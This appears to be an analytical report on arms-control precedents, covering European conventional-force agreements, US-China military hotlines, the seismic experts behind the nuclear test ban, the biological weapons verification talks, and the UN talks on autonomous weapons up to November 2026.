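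The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe followed in November 1990. It limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact had to give up far more than NATO. Over the next five years the parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. By the standard of Downs and colleagues this was a deep agreement, and it is the best example of a weapons limit that came after years of confidence-building.

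Some procedures clearly carried over. As at Stockholm, hosts had no right to refuse the treaty's inspectors access to declared military sites, although they could turn down requests to search elsewhere. In the same week, the wider group of countries adopted the Vienna Document 1990, which "built upon and added to" the Stockholm rules, according to a text reprinted in IFSH (1997). It added a yearly exchange of information about forces and budgets. The United States also reused its inspectors. It had founded an inspection agency in 1988 for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and then sent the agency's staff to check compliance with the conventional forces treaty.

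The record of the negotiators is more mixed. Oleg Grinevsky led the Soviet delegation at Stockholm and then at the conventional forces talks. Goodby had worked on the 1963 test ban and the Helsinki measures before he led the Americans at Stockholm, but he left in 1985, before the breakthrough. James Woolsey, who led the American delegation at the conventional forces talks, had worked on nuclear talks but not at Stockholm. Both governments had Stockholm veterans available, but at least one didn't think it needed one to lead its delegation.

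### Gorbachev's part in it

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race and improve relations with the West. His change of policy could explain both Stockholm and the later treaties, even if Helsinki contributed nothing. If this is the whole explanation, the notification rules came before the weapons cuts but did not cause them, as with the hotline and the test ban.

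The history of the Stockholm conference supports this view. It opened in January 1984, and within a week NATO had proposed notifications, forecasts, observers and inspections. The two sides then argued for eighteen months over whether to adopt such practical measures or the general declarations that Moscow preferred. The forum and most of the proposals were the same in 1986 as in 1984, but agreement became likely only when the Soviet Union indicated in late summer 1986 that it would accept inspections. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm to announce it.

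Ten years of practice under the Helsinki rules had not produced this effect. The Soviet Union announced its enormous Zapad exercise in 1981 without stating how many troops would take part. Talks on reducing forces in central Europe began in Vienna in 1973 and continued for more than fifteen years without a result, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. The conventional forces treaty then took only twenty months to negotiate.

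Gorbachev also changed course on subjects that had no comparable groundwork. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the end of the century and offered on-site inspections to verify it. In December 1988, before the conventional forces talks had opened, he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe. He asked for no treaty in return. A government willing to make such cuts unilaterally doesn't need a decade of exercise notifications to prepare it for limits on its forces.

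The delegates still had to finish the inspection rules after Akhromeyev announced the change of policy, and they did so in less than four weeks. They stopped the conference clock on 19 September, the official deadline, and adopted the text on the 22nd. They could move this quickly because NATO had submitted its proposals more than two and a half years earlier and the working groups had gone through the details. The first American inspectors watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, so both armies had some experience of inspections before the conventional forces talks began.

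Saving time mattered more than usual here. Before signing the treaty in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. Soon afterwards it declared that three army divisions now belonged to the navy, which the treaty didn't cover, and the other parties spent months getting this reversed. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December. If the negotiations had taken two more years, there would have been no Soviet government to sign the treaty, and perhaps no treaty of this kind.

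Lundin, a former Swedish diplomat, gives weight to both explanations. He thinks the measures agreed at the end of the Cold War arguably "helped to pave the way" for both conventional and nuclear disarmament, but he also stresses the role of leaders. He believes governments learned at the Stockholm conference how important definitions and verification are, and that the conference overcame resistance to inspections within several countries' armed forces, not only the Soviet Union's.

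Records of what Soviet officials told one another would be the best evidence for deciding between the two accounts. If officers who had opposed inspections dropped their objections after the 1987 visits, or if Gorbachev's advisers cited the Helsinki exchanges or the naval reviews as proof that openness was safe, earlier agreements helped change Soviet policy. If the records show that the leadership decided for economic and political reasons and overruled the officers each time, the earlier work mainly supplied drafts and trained people. The dates favour the second account, which fits the ready-made tools mechanism.

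### US-China channels that went unanswered

The United States and China are a test case of governments copying these tools without sharing the interest behind them. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which reproduces the text, its purpose was to establish "a stable channel for consultations". It borrowed the private annual meetings of the 1972 agreement but left out the system of signals between ships.

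On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held them for eleven days. Griffiths concludes that the 1998 agreement appears to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. The pilots had no agreed radio frequency or code, and the American crew couldn't understand the Chinese pilot's hand signals. China's foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, War on the Rocks reports. The two countries had also set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998. Michael Green, who worked on Asia in George W. Bush's White House, told The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Bush tried a dozen times to reach Jiang Zemin without success.

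A defence telephone link agreed in 2008 did little better. Either side must request a call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune (2023). Kristen Gunness, an analyst at the Rand Corporation, recalled an American call during an incident in March 2009: "No one answered. It just rang." In August 2022, during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, neither Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin nor the top US general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart.

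In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister. China refused. Its defence ministry said the shooting had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue", The Washington Times (2023) reported. The equipment worked and Beijing had received the request, but Chinese leaders withhold military contact when they are displeased. Washington has done the same, suspending military contacts after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

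Calls have succeeded at other times. Milley spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. The maritime consultations, which China had cancelled after Pelosi's visit, resumed in April 2024, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. But a crisis channel is of limited use if it closes during crises, and the AI incident channel of 2026 could fail in the same way.

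An article from the U.S. Naval Institute gives several reasons why the arrangements with China have worked less well than the 1972 agreement with Moscow. The Soviet and American navies kept their complaints private, and a Soviet admiral once admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promised to punish him. Today either side may publish a video of an incident first, which makes such an admission unlikely. The 1972 agreement also bound the two governments, while defence ministries signed the later ones with China, whose leaders have repeatedly ordered their ministry to break off contacts.

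The last reason in the article is probably the most important. Washington wants its ships and aircraft to operate safely near China, whereas Beijing wants them to leave, so rules that make American patrols safer may look to Beijing like a concession. The Soviet navy, by contrast, had ships on every ocean and wanted protection from harassment as much as the Americans did. This difference also matters for the proposal to fix the problem by copying the 1972 agreement more closely, which Pedrozo (2012) thought Washington was right to reject. Later experience gives his doubts some support, because confrontations continued after the two countries adopted detailed rules for encounters at sea in 2014, including language from the 1972 agreement against aiming guns and radars.

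### What became of the European agreements

The European agreements outlasted the conditions that produced them, but not indefinitely. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007, after NATO countries refused to ratify an updated version until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia withdrew completely in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty.

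The notification rules failed more gradually. The Stockholm text exempts exercises that begin without warning to the troops themselves, because a commander can't give 42 days' notice of a surprise drill. The later Vienna Documents kept this exemption, and Russia used it in 2014 for an exercise of about 150,000 troops as it seized Crimea. In 2017 Russia declared 12,700 troops for another Zapad exercise, just below the 13,000 that by then required it to invite observers. When Ukraine formally asked in February 2022 for an explanation of the forces gathering on its borders, Russia didn't answer, and it invaded less than two weeks later.

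These rules had made it difficult for governments that didn't want war to surprise each other. They gave Ukraine one more sign of the coming attack, but they couldn't restrain a government that had decided to go to war. Some of what the agreements achieved lasted, since the tanks destroyed in the early 1990s could not return to service, but governments could quickly stop admitting inspectors.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which never limited weapons, has outlived the treaty on conventional forces. American and Russian naval delegations still met in Washington in July 2019, five years after Russia seized Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). Some meetings have been several years apart, according to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute. But neither navy gains from an accidental collision, even when their governments are close to war, so both still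 have a reason to keep the rules. Russia, by contrast, lost its reason to announce troop movements once it wanted to surprise its neighbour.

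## Expert groups that worked ahead of political agreement

Delegates at Stockholm could finish the inspection rules within weeks of the Soviet change of policy because NATO had submitted drafts years earlier. Scientists have sometimes done much more preparation before a political agreement. In 1976 a group of seismologists began meeting in Geneva to work out how countries could monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and their design became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. In 1992 and 1993 another group, VEREX, assessed ways of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001.

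### Seismologists without a treaty

A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a deep underground test may release none. The main evidence is then its seismic waves, which analysts have to distinguish from those of earthquakes. Experts from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to do this in Geneva in 1958. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal there for up to 170 stations on land. Inspectors would still have had to check some events on site, about 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one.

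Nobody built the network. When new research made underground tests look harder to detect, the Soviet delegation dismissed the research as an attempt to prevent agreement. American opponents of a test ban treated it as proof that nobody could verify a ban, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*.

After another expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and wanted a standing group with a political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and in July 1976 the forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Johnson (2009) writes in *Unfinished Business* that non-nuclear and non-aligned states had insisted on the group, partly to answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. The group had to specify a network of stations, the links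 between them and the work of the data centres. Its members, who included Americans and Soviets, didn't have to agree on whether a ban was a good idea.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began their own talks on a ban in 1977. Those talks stopped after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, and formal negotiations on a complete ban resumed only in January 1994. The seismologists kept meeting throughout. They agreed that each station would routinely send a short summary of every signal, with its arrival time, frequency and strength, and would supply the full recording on request if an event looked interesting. At first, analysts read the traces by eye and sent their results by telex over the world's weather network. The group then tested its ideas in three worldwide trials.

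| Trial | What the stations sent | Where analysts processed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Summaries, mostly over the weather network | Experimental data centres |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, over faster links | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Data from more than 200 stations, eventually including other technologies | One prototype centre in Arlington |

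The data came mainly from earthquakes, so countries could practise together without giving up any nuclear tests. This made the work easy to continue when relations were bad, but it also let governments take part for years without moving closer to accepting a ban.

### Instruments at the test sites

Governments had more trouble agreeing to put instruments near their test sites. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then it had sent troops into Afghanistan, and Washington decided it couldn't export the equipment. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) use this case to show that the obstacle was American unwillingness rather than seismology.

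Private scientists succeeded where the governments had failed. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor the two countries' main nuclear test sites. The scientists set up three stations around the Soviet site in Kazakhstan that summer. The following year, they set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons to calibrate their instruments. According to Johnson, the project showed that nearby stations could detect a nuclear explosion of one kiloton, equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT, even if the testers muffled it.

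The Soviet Union let the scientists in because Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted a test ban. He had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985, nine months before the agreement. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) approved the project and ordered an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. Johnson credits the project with helping Gorbachev win support for extending his moratorium, but it had little immediate effect in Washington. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for twelve more stations in the Soviet Union, while a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had "no hard data" from there. The Soviet Union had resumed testing that February.

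The governments' own project concerned a less ambitious treaty. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. Reagan's administration said that seismic estimates of an explosion's size were too uncertain and favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They estimate the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortens.

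At their summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment to help them settle the treaty's verification rules (Reagan Library, 1988). Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Ifft recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that both sides came away more confident that they could verify the limit. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

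The cables in Nevada measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismic instruments, which the Americans had called unreliable, measured it at 140. CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, because the country conducting the test has to let the other side drill beside the bomb. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some American officials saw this as an advantage, because the more time the two sides spent on methods that were useless for monitoring a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist one.

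Van der Vink worked for a university consortium that was installing seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine worked for the environmental organisation behind the 1986 project. Both therefore had reason to prefer seismology. But Gaffney himself opposed a test ban, so his account of the delaying tactic is hard to dismiss. Joint technical work can build confidence in one treaty while helping a government put off a more demanding one.

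### From the trials to the treaty

Three halts in nuclear testing brought governments back to negotiations. Gorbachev announced a new Soviet moratorium in October 1991, after leaks from underground tests had led to a protest movement in Kazakhstan. France stopped testing in April 1992. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush called an American moratorium "highly objectionable" but signed it into law because Congress had attached it to a spending bill. Johnson attributes these decisions mainly to campaigners and the end of the Cold War. She had run Greenpeace's campaign against testing and may give campaigners too much credit, but it would be hard to argue that seismologists persuaded Bush to sign.

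The years of preparation became very useful once negotiations opened in January 1994. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist who had belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts since 1976, coordinated the work on the monitoring system. His team gave delegates six designs to choose from and explained what each would cost and detect. Johnson calls this work the most genuinely multilateral part of the negotiations. It still led to a political dispute in January 1996, when Russia suddenly demanded more stations near other countries' test sites and China objected. American diplomats resolved the dispute partly by moving a planned station from California to Nevada.

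On-site inspections were much more contentious, and the United States and China eventually struck a bargain that everyone else had to accept. Inspectors might see military secrets, so governments would probably have fought harder over inspections however well scientists had prepared them. The seismologists therefore probably don't deserve all the credit for the difference.

The other monitoring technologies make a fairer comparison. Besides seismic stations, the treaty provides for instruments that detect radioactive particles and gases, underwater sound, and very low-frequency sound in the air. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four, largely because of the group's work. Yet negotiators agreed on all four within the same two and a half years. They modelled the other networks on the seismic one, so the group's work probably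 saved time there too, but evidently not every technology needed twenty years of preparation.

A treaty with weaker verification might also have been possible. Early in the talks, Australia, Mexico and Russia thought states could rely largely on their own intelligence and existing scientific stations. The group's work may therefore have improved the treaty's monitoring more than it improved the chances of a treaty.

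Much of that work passed directly to the treaty's organisation in Vienna. The prototype data centre ran until February 2000, and its bulletins covered 99,212 seismic events. It handed over its software in stages until early 2002. Many members of the group joined the organisation's staff or represented their governments on its verification working group. The organisation could not quickly have found other seismologists who had already run a worldwide monitoring system together.

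The treaty has not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States, have not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Vienna-based CTBTO (2026) still lists being ready for "when the Treaty enters into force" among its main tasks.

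Its monitoring system works anyway. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna report in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the organisation had certified 303 of 337 planned facilities by late 2021, and that the system detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

The Senate vote also counts against the hope that early technical work will calm political debate. Hafemeister, in *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, concluded from other ratifications that presenting technical issues early makes them much less political at the end. Scientists had been presenting these issues for more than twenty years, but opponents in the Senate still attacked the treaty's verification. These attacks surprised the American negotiators, who had pushed through strict terms to satisfy senators.

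### VEREX and the biological weapons protocol

In 1991, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention decided to look for ways to check compliance with it. They asked a group of government experts, which became known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), to consider the question only "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group met for four sessions of about two weeks each. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) identifies 21 possible measures, from surveying scientific publications to inspecting laboratories and taking samples.

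The United States took part in VEREX, which adopted its report by consensus, according to FAS (1993). The experts agreed that some of the measures would help strengthen the convention and that combining them could offset weaknesses in each. This cautious finding left the hardest choices to others. The 1994 BWC Special Conference noted that it was the first opportunity to bring political considerations into the assessment.

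The conference created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement. The group's mandate included considering the VEREX measures, which gave them a clear route into a treaty. Verification was also to be "reliable, cost effective, non-discriminatory" and as unintrusive as possible, according to the mandate as quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025). By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft under which states would declare their most relevant facilities, receive visits and submit to investigations if others suspected them of cheating.

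On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not accept the draft even with changes. The United States argued that the draft would not catch a country determined to cheat but would endanger the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against biological attack. In December it tried to end the group's mandate, the convention's review conference broke off for a year, and the protocol talks never resumed.

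The biologists had a harder problem than the seismologists. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from abroad because it shakes the ground far beyond the border. But a government can grow dangerous microbes in equipment that also makes vaccines, and nobody abroad may notice. Checking compliance therefore requires visits, which could reveal more about honest companies and laboratories than a seismic station does. VEREX also had only eight weeks of meetings and no worldwide trials. More time might have produced better methods, but they probably would not have won over a government that thought the whole approach unsuitable for biology.

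Elections mattered in both cases. Johnson thinks the American test moratorium would probably have ended in 1993 if George H. W. Bush had won a second term. In 2001, George W. Bush's administration rejected the biological protocol, after the Clinton administration had taken part in the talks for six years. Two groups are too few to show how much of the difference between them came from biology and how much from who was president.

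As of 2026, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no binding verification system. A working group created in 2022 took up compliance and verification again, along with six other subjects. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that the new group does not affect the mandate of the earlier one, whose talks stopped in 2001, so states could in principle return to those talks.

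Some participants in the talks continued to work on arms control. Tóth, who was also the group's coordinator for confidence-building measures (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1996), later ran the test-ban organisation in Vienna. John Borrie, a New Zealand diplomat in the protocol talks, returned to the subject as a researcher (Borrie, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*). Failed talks can evidently train people, as Aguirre's idea of a dry run requires, but after 25 years that training has not produced a biological agreement.

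### Whether experts can make governments want an agreement

In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) argues that experts did more than supply designs. Nobody had ever fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders could not learn from experience what one would be like or how to prevent it. They depended instead on theories and models from a community of American scientists and strategists, including the idea that two enemies could make each other safer by limiting their weapons together. Politicians selected some of the community's ideas, governments built them into policy, and the ideas then spread abroad. Political scientists call such a network of specialists with shared beliefs about cause and effect an epistemic community.

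The Pugwash conferences show how ideas could spread to the Soviet Union. Scientists from East and West first met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957 and continued to meet privately throughout the Cold War. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed using sealed automatic seismic stations to monitor a test ban. That December Khrushchev offered to accept three, but the two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections.

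A more ambitious idea took longer to spread. From 1964, Americans at Pugwash argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Many Soviets found it absurd to object to a purely defensive weapon, and Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the argument when American leaders made it to him in 1967. Five years later, the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

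If Pugwash helped to change Soviet thinking, experts changed what leaders thought was in their interest, rather than only preparing for an agreement that leaders already wanted. But the United States had meanwhile begun building its own missile defences, which gave Moscow a simpler reason to want limits. Soviet leaders may have adopted the scientists' argument because it suited them, though they would still have needed it to explain why both sides should give up defences. The two explanations are compatible, and it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

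Adler's theory leaves room for this, since it holds that politicians select the ideas that spread. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, concede that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices that experts develop. Politicians can also choose between experts. In 1995, when Clinton's government was deciding whether the test ban should allow very small explosions, scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories wanted an exemption, while independent scientists said the country could do without one. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, chose a complete ban. Johnson thinks she did so largely on principle and used the scientists' arguments to defend her decision.

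Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has drawn lessons for military AI from Adler's work. In a comment on the forum post *The emergence of cooperation*, he concludes that communities of experts can strongly influence powerful institutions if they act strategically. The seismologists and VEREX are weaker evidence for this than Pugwash, because they worked on verification at governments' request. Neither case shows that technical preparation makes a government want an agreement.

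Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one quickly. Ifft was deputy head of the American delegation that negotiated the 150-kiloton limit in Moscow in 1974. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev wanted a treaty to sign at their summit, and the delegations wrote it in five weeks. Scientists from both sides went up to the blackboard during formal meetings. But the limit was high, and it did not take effect for nearly two years, during which both countries could test larger weapons. The treaty also relied on data exchanges that were to begin only after ratification, and the resulting uncertainty fed years of accusations that the Soviet Union was cheating.

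Technical preparation can shorten a negotiation like this and help produce a verifiable treaty, but it has to begin before anyone knows whether governments will want the result. The seismologists had been working for 18 years when the test-ban negotiations opened. They held a workshop in Sicily in November 1993, two months before the negotiations began, to plan their third trial, and could start full operations a year into the talks.

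## Thirteen years of UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013. Their job is harder than that of the seismologists there, who could design a monitoring system without agreeing on whether to ban nuclear tests. The diplomats have to agree on the rules themselves, and any of the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can block an agreement. So far they have produced eleven principles, a description of the weapons and a set of draft rules, none of which is binding.

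### From science fiction to eleven principles

In November 2013 the member states asked their chairperson to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014. Two more meetings followed in 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* recalls that the subject still seemed closer to science fiction than to military planning. Some governments promised not to pursue more autonomous weapons, and many doubted that AI would be much use in war. Most of them would have given up little by accepting a ban, but nobody knew what the weapons would look like or what a ban should cover.

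The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) created the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. The group adopted ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. The first is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Under the principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability can't pass to a machine. States should check whether new weapons are lawful, protect them from hackers and terrorists, and assess the risks during design and testing. One principle is to avoid describing the technology as if it were human, and another is to avoid hampering its peaceful uses. The 2019 principle allows people and machines to interact in various ways, as long as the weapon's use is lawful.

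The principles don't ban anything that was previously legal. They mention a chain of human command but don't require a person to control the weapon itself. Russia and the United States objected at one session to discussing human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*.

The Group was supposed to give the December 2021 review conference a report, but its members couldn't agree on one. The chairperson issued a summary instead, which Digital Watch describes in *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The conference then failed to start treaty negotiations. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. The Group got ten more days of meetings in 2022 and a mandate that the campaign group Stop Killer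 Robots called "ambiguous".

### Three mandates

The talks have advanced slowly, as the Group's mandates show. In 2021 governments told the Group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), and in November 2026 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Governments have never said that the instrument must be a treaty.

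An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct. The 2023 mandate left this open, so governments that wanted a treaty could draft alongside governments that didn't. It was also the Group's first three-year mandate. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this allowed the Group to concentrate its efforts, and governments hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Group, needed until September 2026 to finish.

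### The rolling text

In den Bosch introduced a draft of the elements in August 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots warned at the time that no state would have to adopt the final version. But the draft gave delegates specific wording to argue about, and In den Bosch later said it had helped them move from political positions to legal, military and technical questions.

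The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the type of target in advance. It also counts if it only destroys equipment, which made the word "lethal" less important, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping it, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

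Much of the draft restates existing law. It bans the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, or have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. Armies were already forbidden to use such weapons, whether or not they were autonomous. The draft goes further in telling states how to keep people in charge:

- They should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own.
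- The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's intervention, even through machine learning during the operation.
- People should be able to switch it off in time, or it should disable itself.

States would also have to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully, though they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Before deploying lawful ones, states should test them under realistic conditions, train the operators and reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. If something goes wrong, each state is to investigate its own conduct.

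In September 2025, Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that 42 states were ready to negotiate from this draft. Late that year, a group of states said in a paper circulated by the United Nations (2025) that the draft, though unfinished, was already "a sufficient basis" for completing the mandate. But the draft was headed with a warning that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

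### What the September report left out

The Group's last session began on 31 August 2026. On the Thursday morning, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a shorter draft and explained his changes. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he deleted one paragraph that had gone through many versions because delegations couldn't settle on its wording. Some refused to accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" could have weakened obligations that states already had. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph covered the manufacture of the weapons, among other things. In den Bosch moved the most disputed paragraphs, on the role of people, to an informal meeting that evening.

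Many delegations said they could accept Thursday's draft. South Korea's delegate said the Group had reached its destination. Switzerland called the draft the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward, and Brazil said further dilution would be untenable. France and Portugal reminded the others that they weren't writing a treaty and could be flexible.

The Group adopted its report in the early hours of Saturday, after more cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the cuts. A comparison with the December draft shows some of what was removed.

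| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the weapons are | Described | Described, by consensus |
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgment, with an explanation of both |
| Law that people must uphold | International law, especially humanitarian law | Only the law of armed conflict |
| Weapons with effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use banned | No clear ban, according to Brazil |
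| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States shall refrain | Paragraph deleted |
| Ethical considerations | People must give them due regard | Reference deleted |
| Weapons that change their own mission | Significant changes need human intervention | Left for later work, according to France |

Human Rights Watch also says the report lost references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil complained that the references to predictability, reliability and traceability had been in every earlier version of the rolling text. But the December 2025 version contains none of the four words, so delegates must have added or restored them during 2026. Armenia still welcomed safeguards on reliability in the draft it saw on Thursday, which suggests that at least that reference disappeared in the last day and a half.

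The existing rules apply whether or not the report repeats them, so the deletions don't make unlawful weapons lawful. But the report gives designers and commanders less guidance than the draft did on how to obey those rules, and a new text was supposed to provide that guidance. States that had called Thursday's version the minimum accepted less two days later. Without a report, they would have been back where they were in 2021, and German diplomats thought the concessions were justified because a consensus result of this kind was "so rarely seen in Geneva".

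### What governments wanted next

The following week, delegates met to prepare for the November review conference. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, they were polite about the report but held very different views on what should follow.

Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It argued that existing law was enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how people control its own weapons. It also said that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

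The United States was more supportive of the talks than of a treaty. It had co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons in 2023, and it now praised the agreed description and the paragraphs on human judgment. It wanted a mandate of several years, more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical problems. Jurist reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms in November.

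In a much shorter statement, China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the result should be binding. In 2022 it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined narrowly as weapons that, among other characteristics, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would require little of the states that build autonomous weapons, including China.

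Pakistan has long wanted binding rules. In 2024 it submitted its own elements of a legal instrument, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Løvold reported that at the November conference Pakistan told the other members they faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority. Austria argued that another mandate merely to discuss the weapons would settle nothing. Panama doubted that repeating the same discussions was worth the cost, and proposed cutting them to five days a year if the mandate stayed much the same.

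Britain and India, which Kahn listed as opponents in 2021, had become less conspicuous in their opposition. Both welcomed the September report. Britain wanted to build on it but didn't say whether the result should be a treaty, while India preferred more deliberation and worried about stigmatising new technology. Singapore hoped for binding rules eventually but warned against a premature treaty that left out the countries with the most advanced weapons.

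### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating a binding protocol. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the agenda on Monday 16 November and that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening. A clear majority still backed a protocol by 2028.

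Løvold described the changes that followed as "death by a thousand paper cuts", borrowing the phrase from a Washington Post report of 26 September on how the United States and Russia had weakened the earlier text. His account shows how the wording changed over the last two nights.

| When | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
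| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Drop "framework", then replace the protocol with an instrument that has binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
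| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

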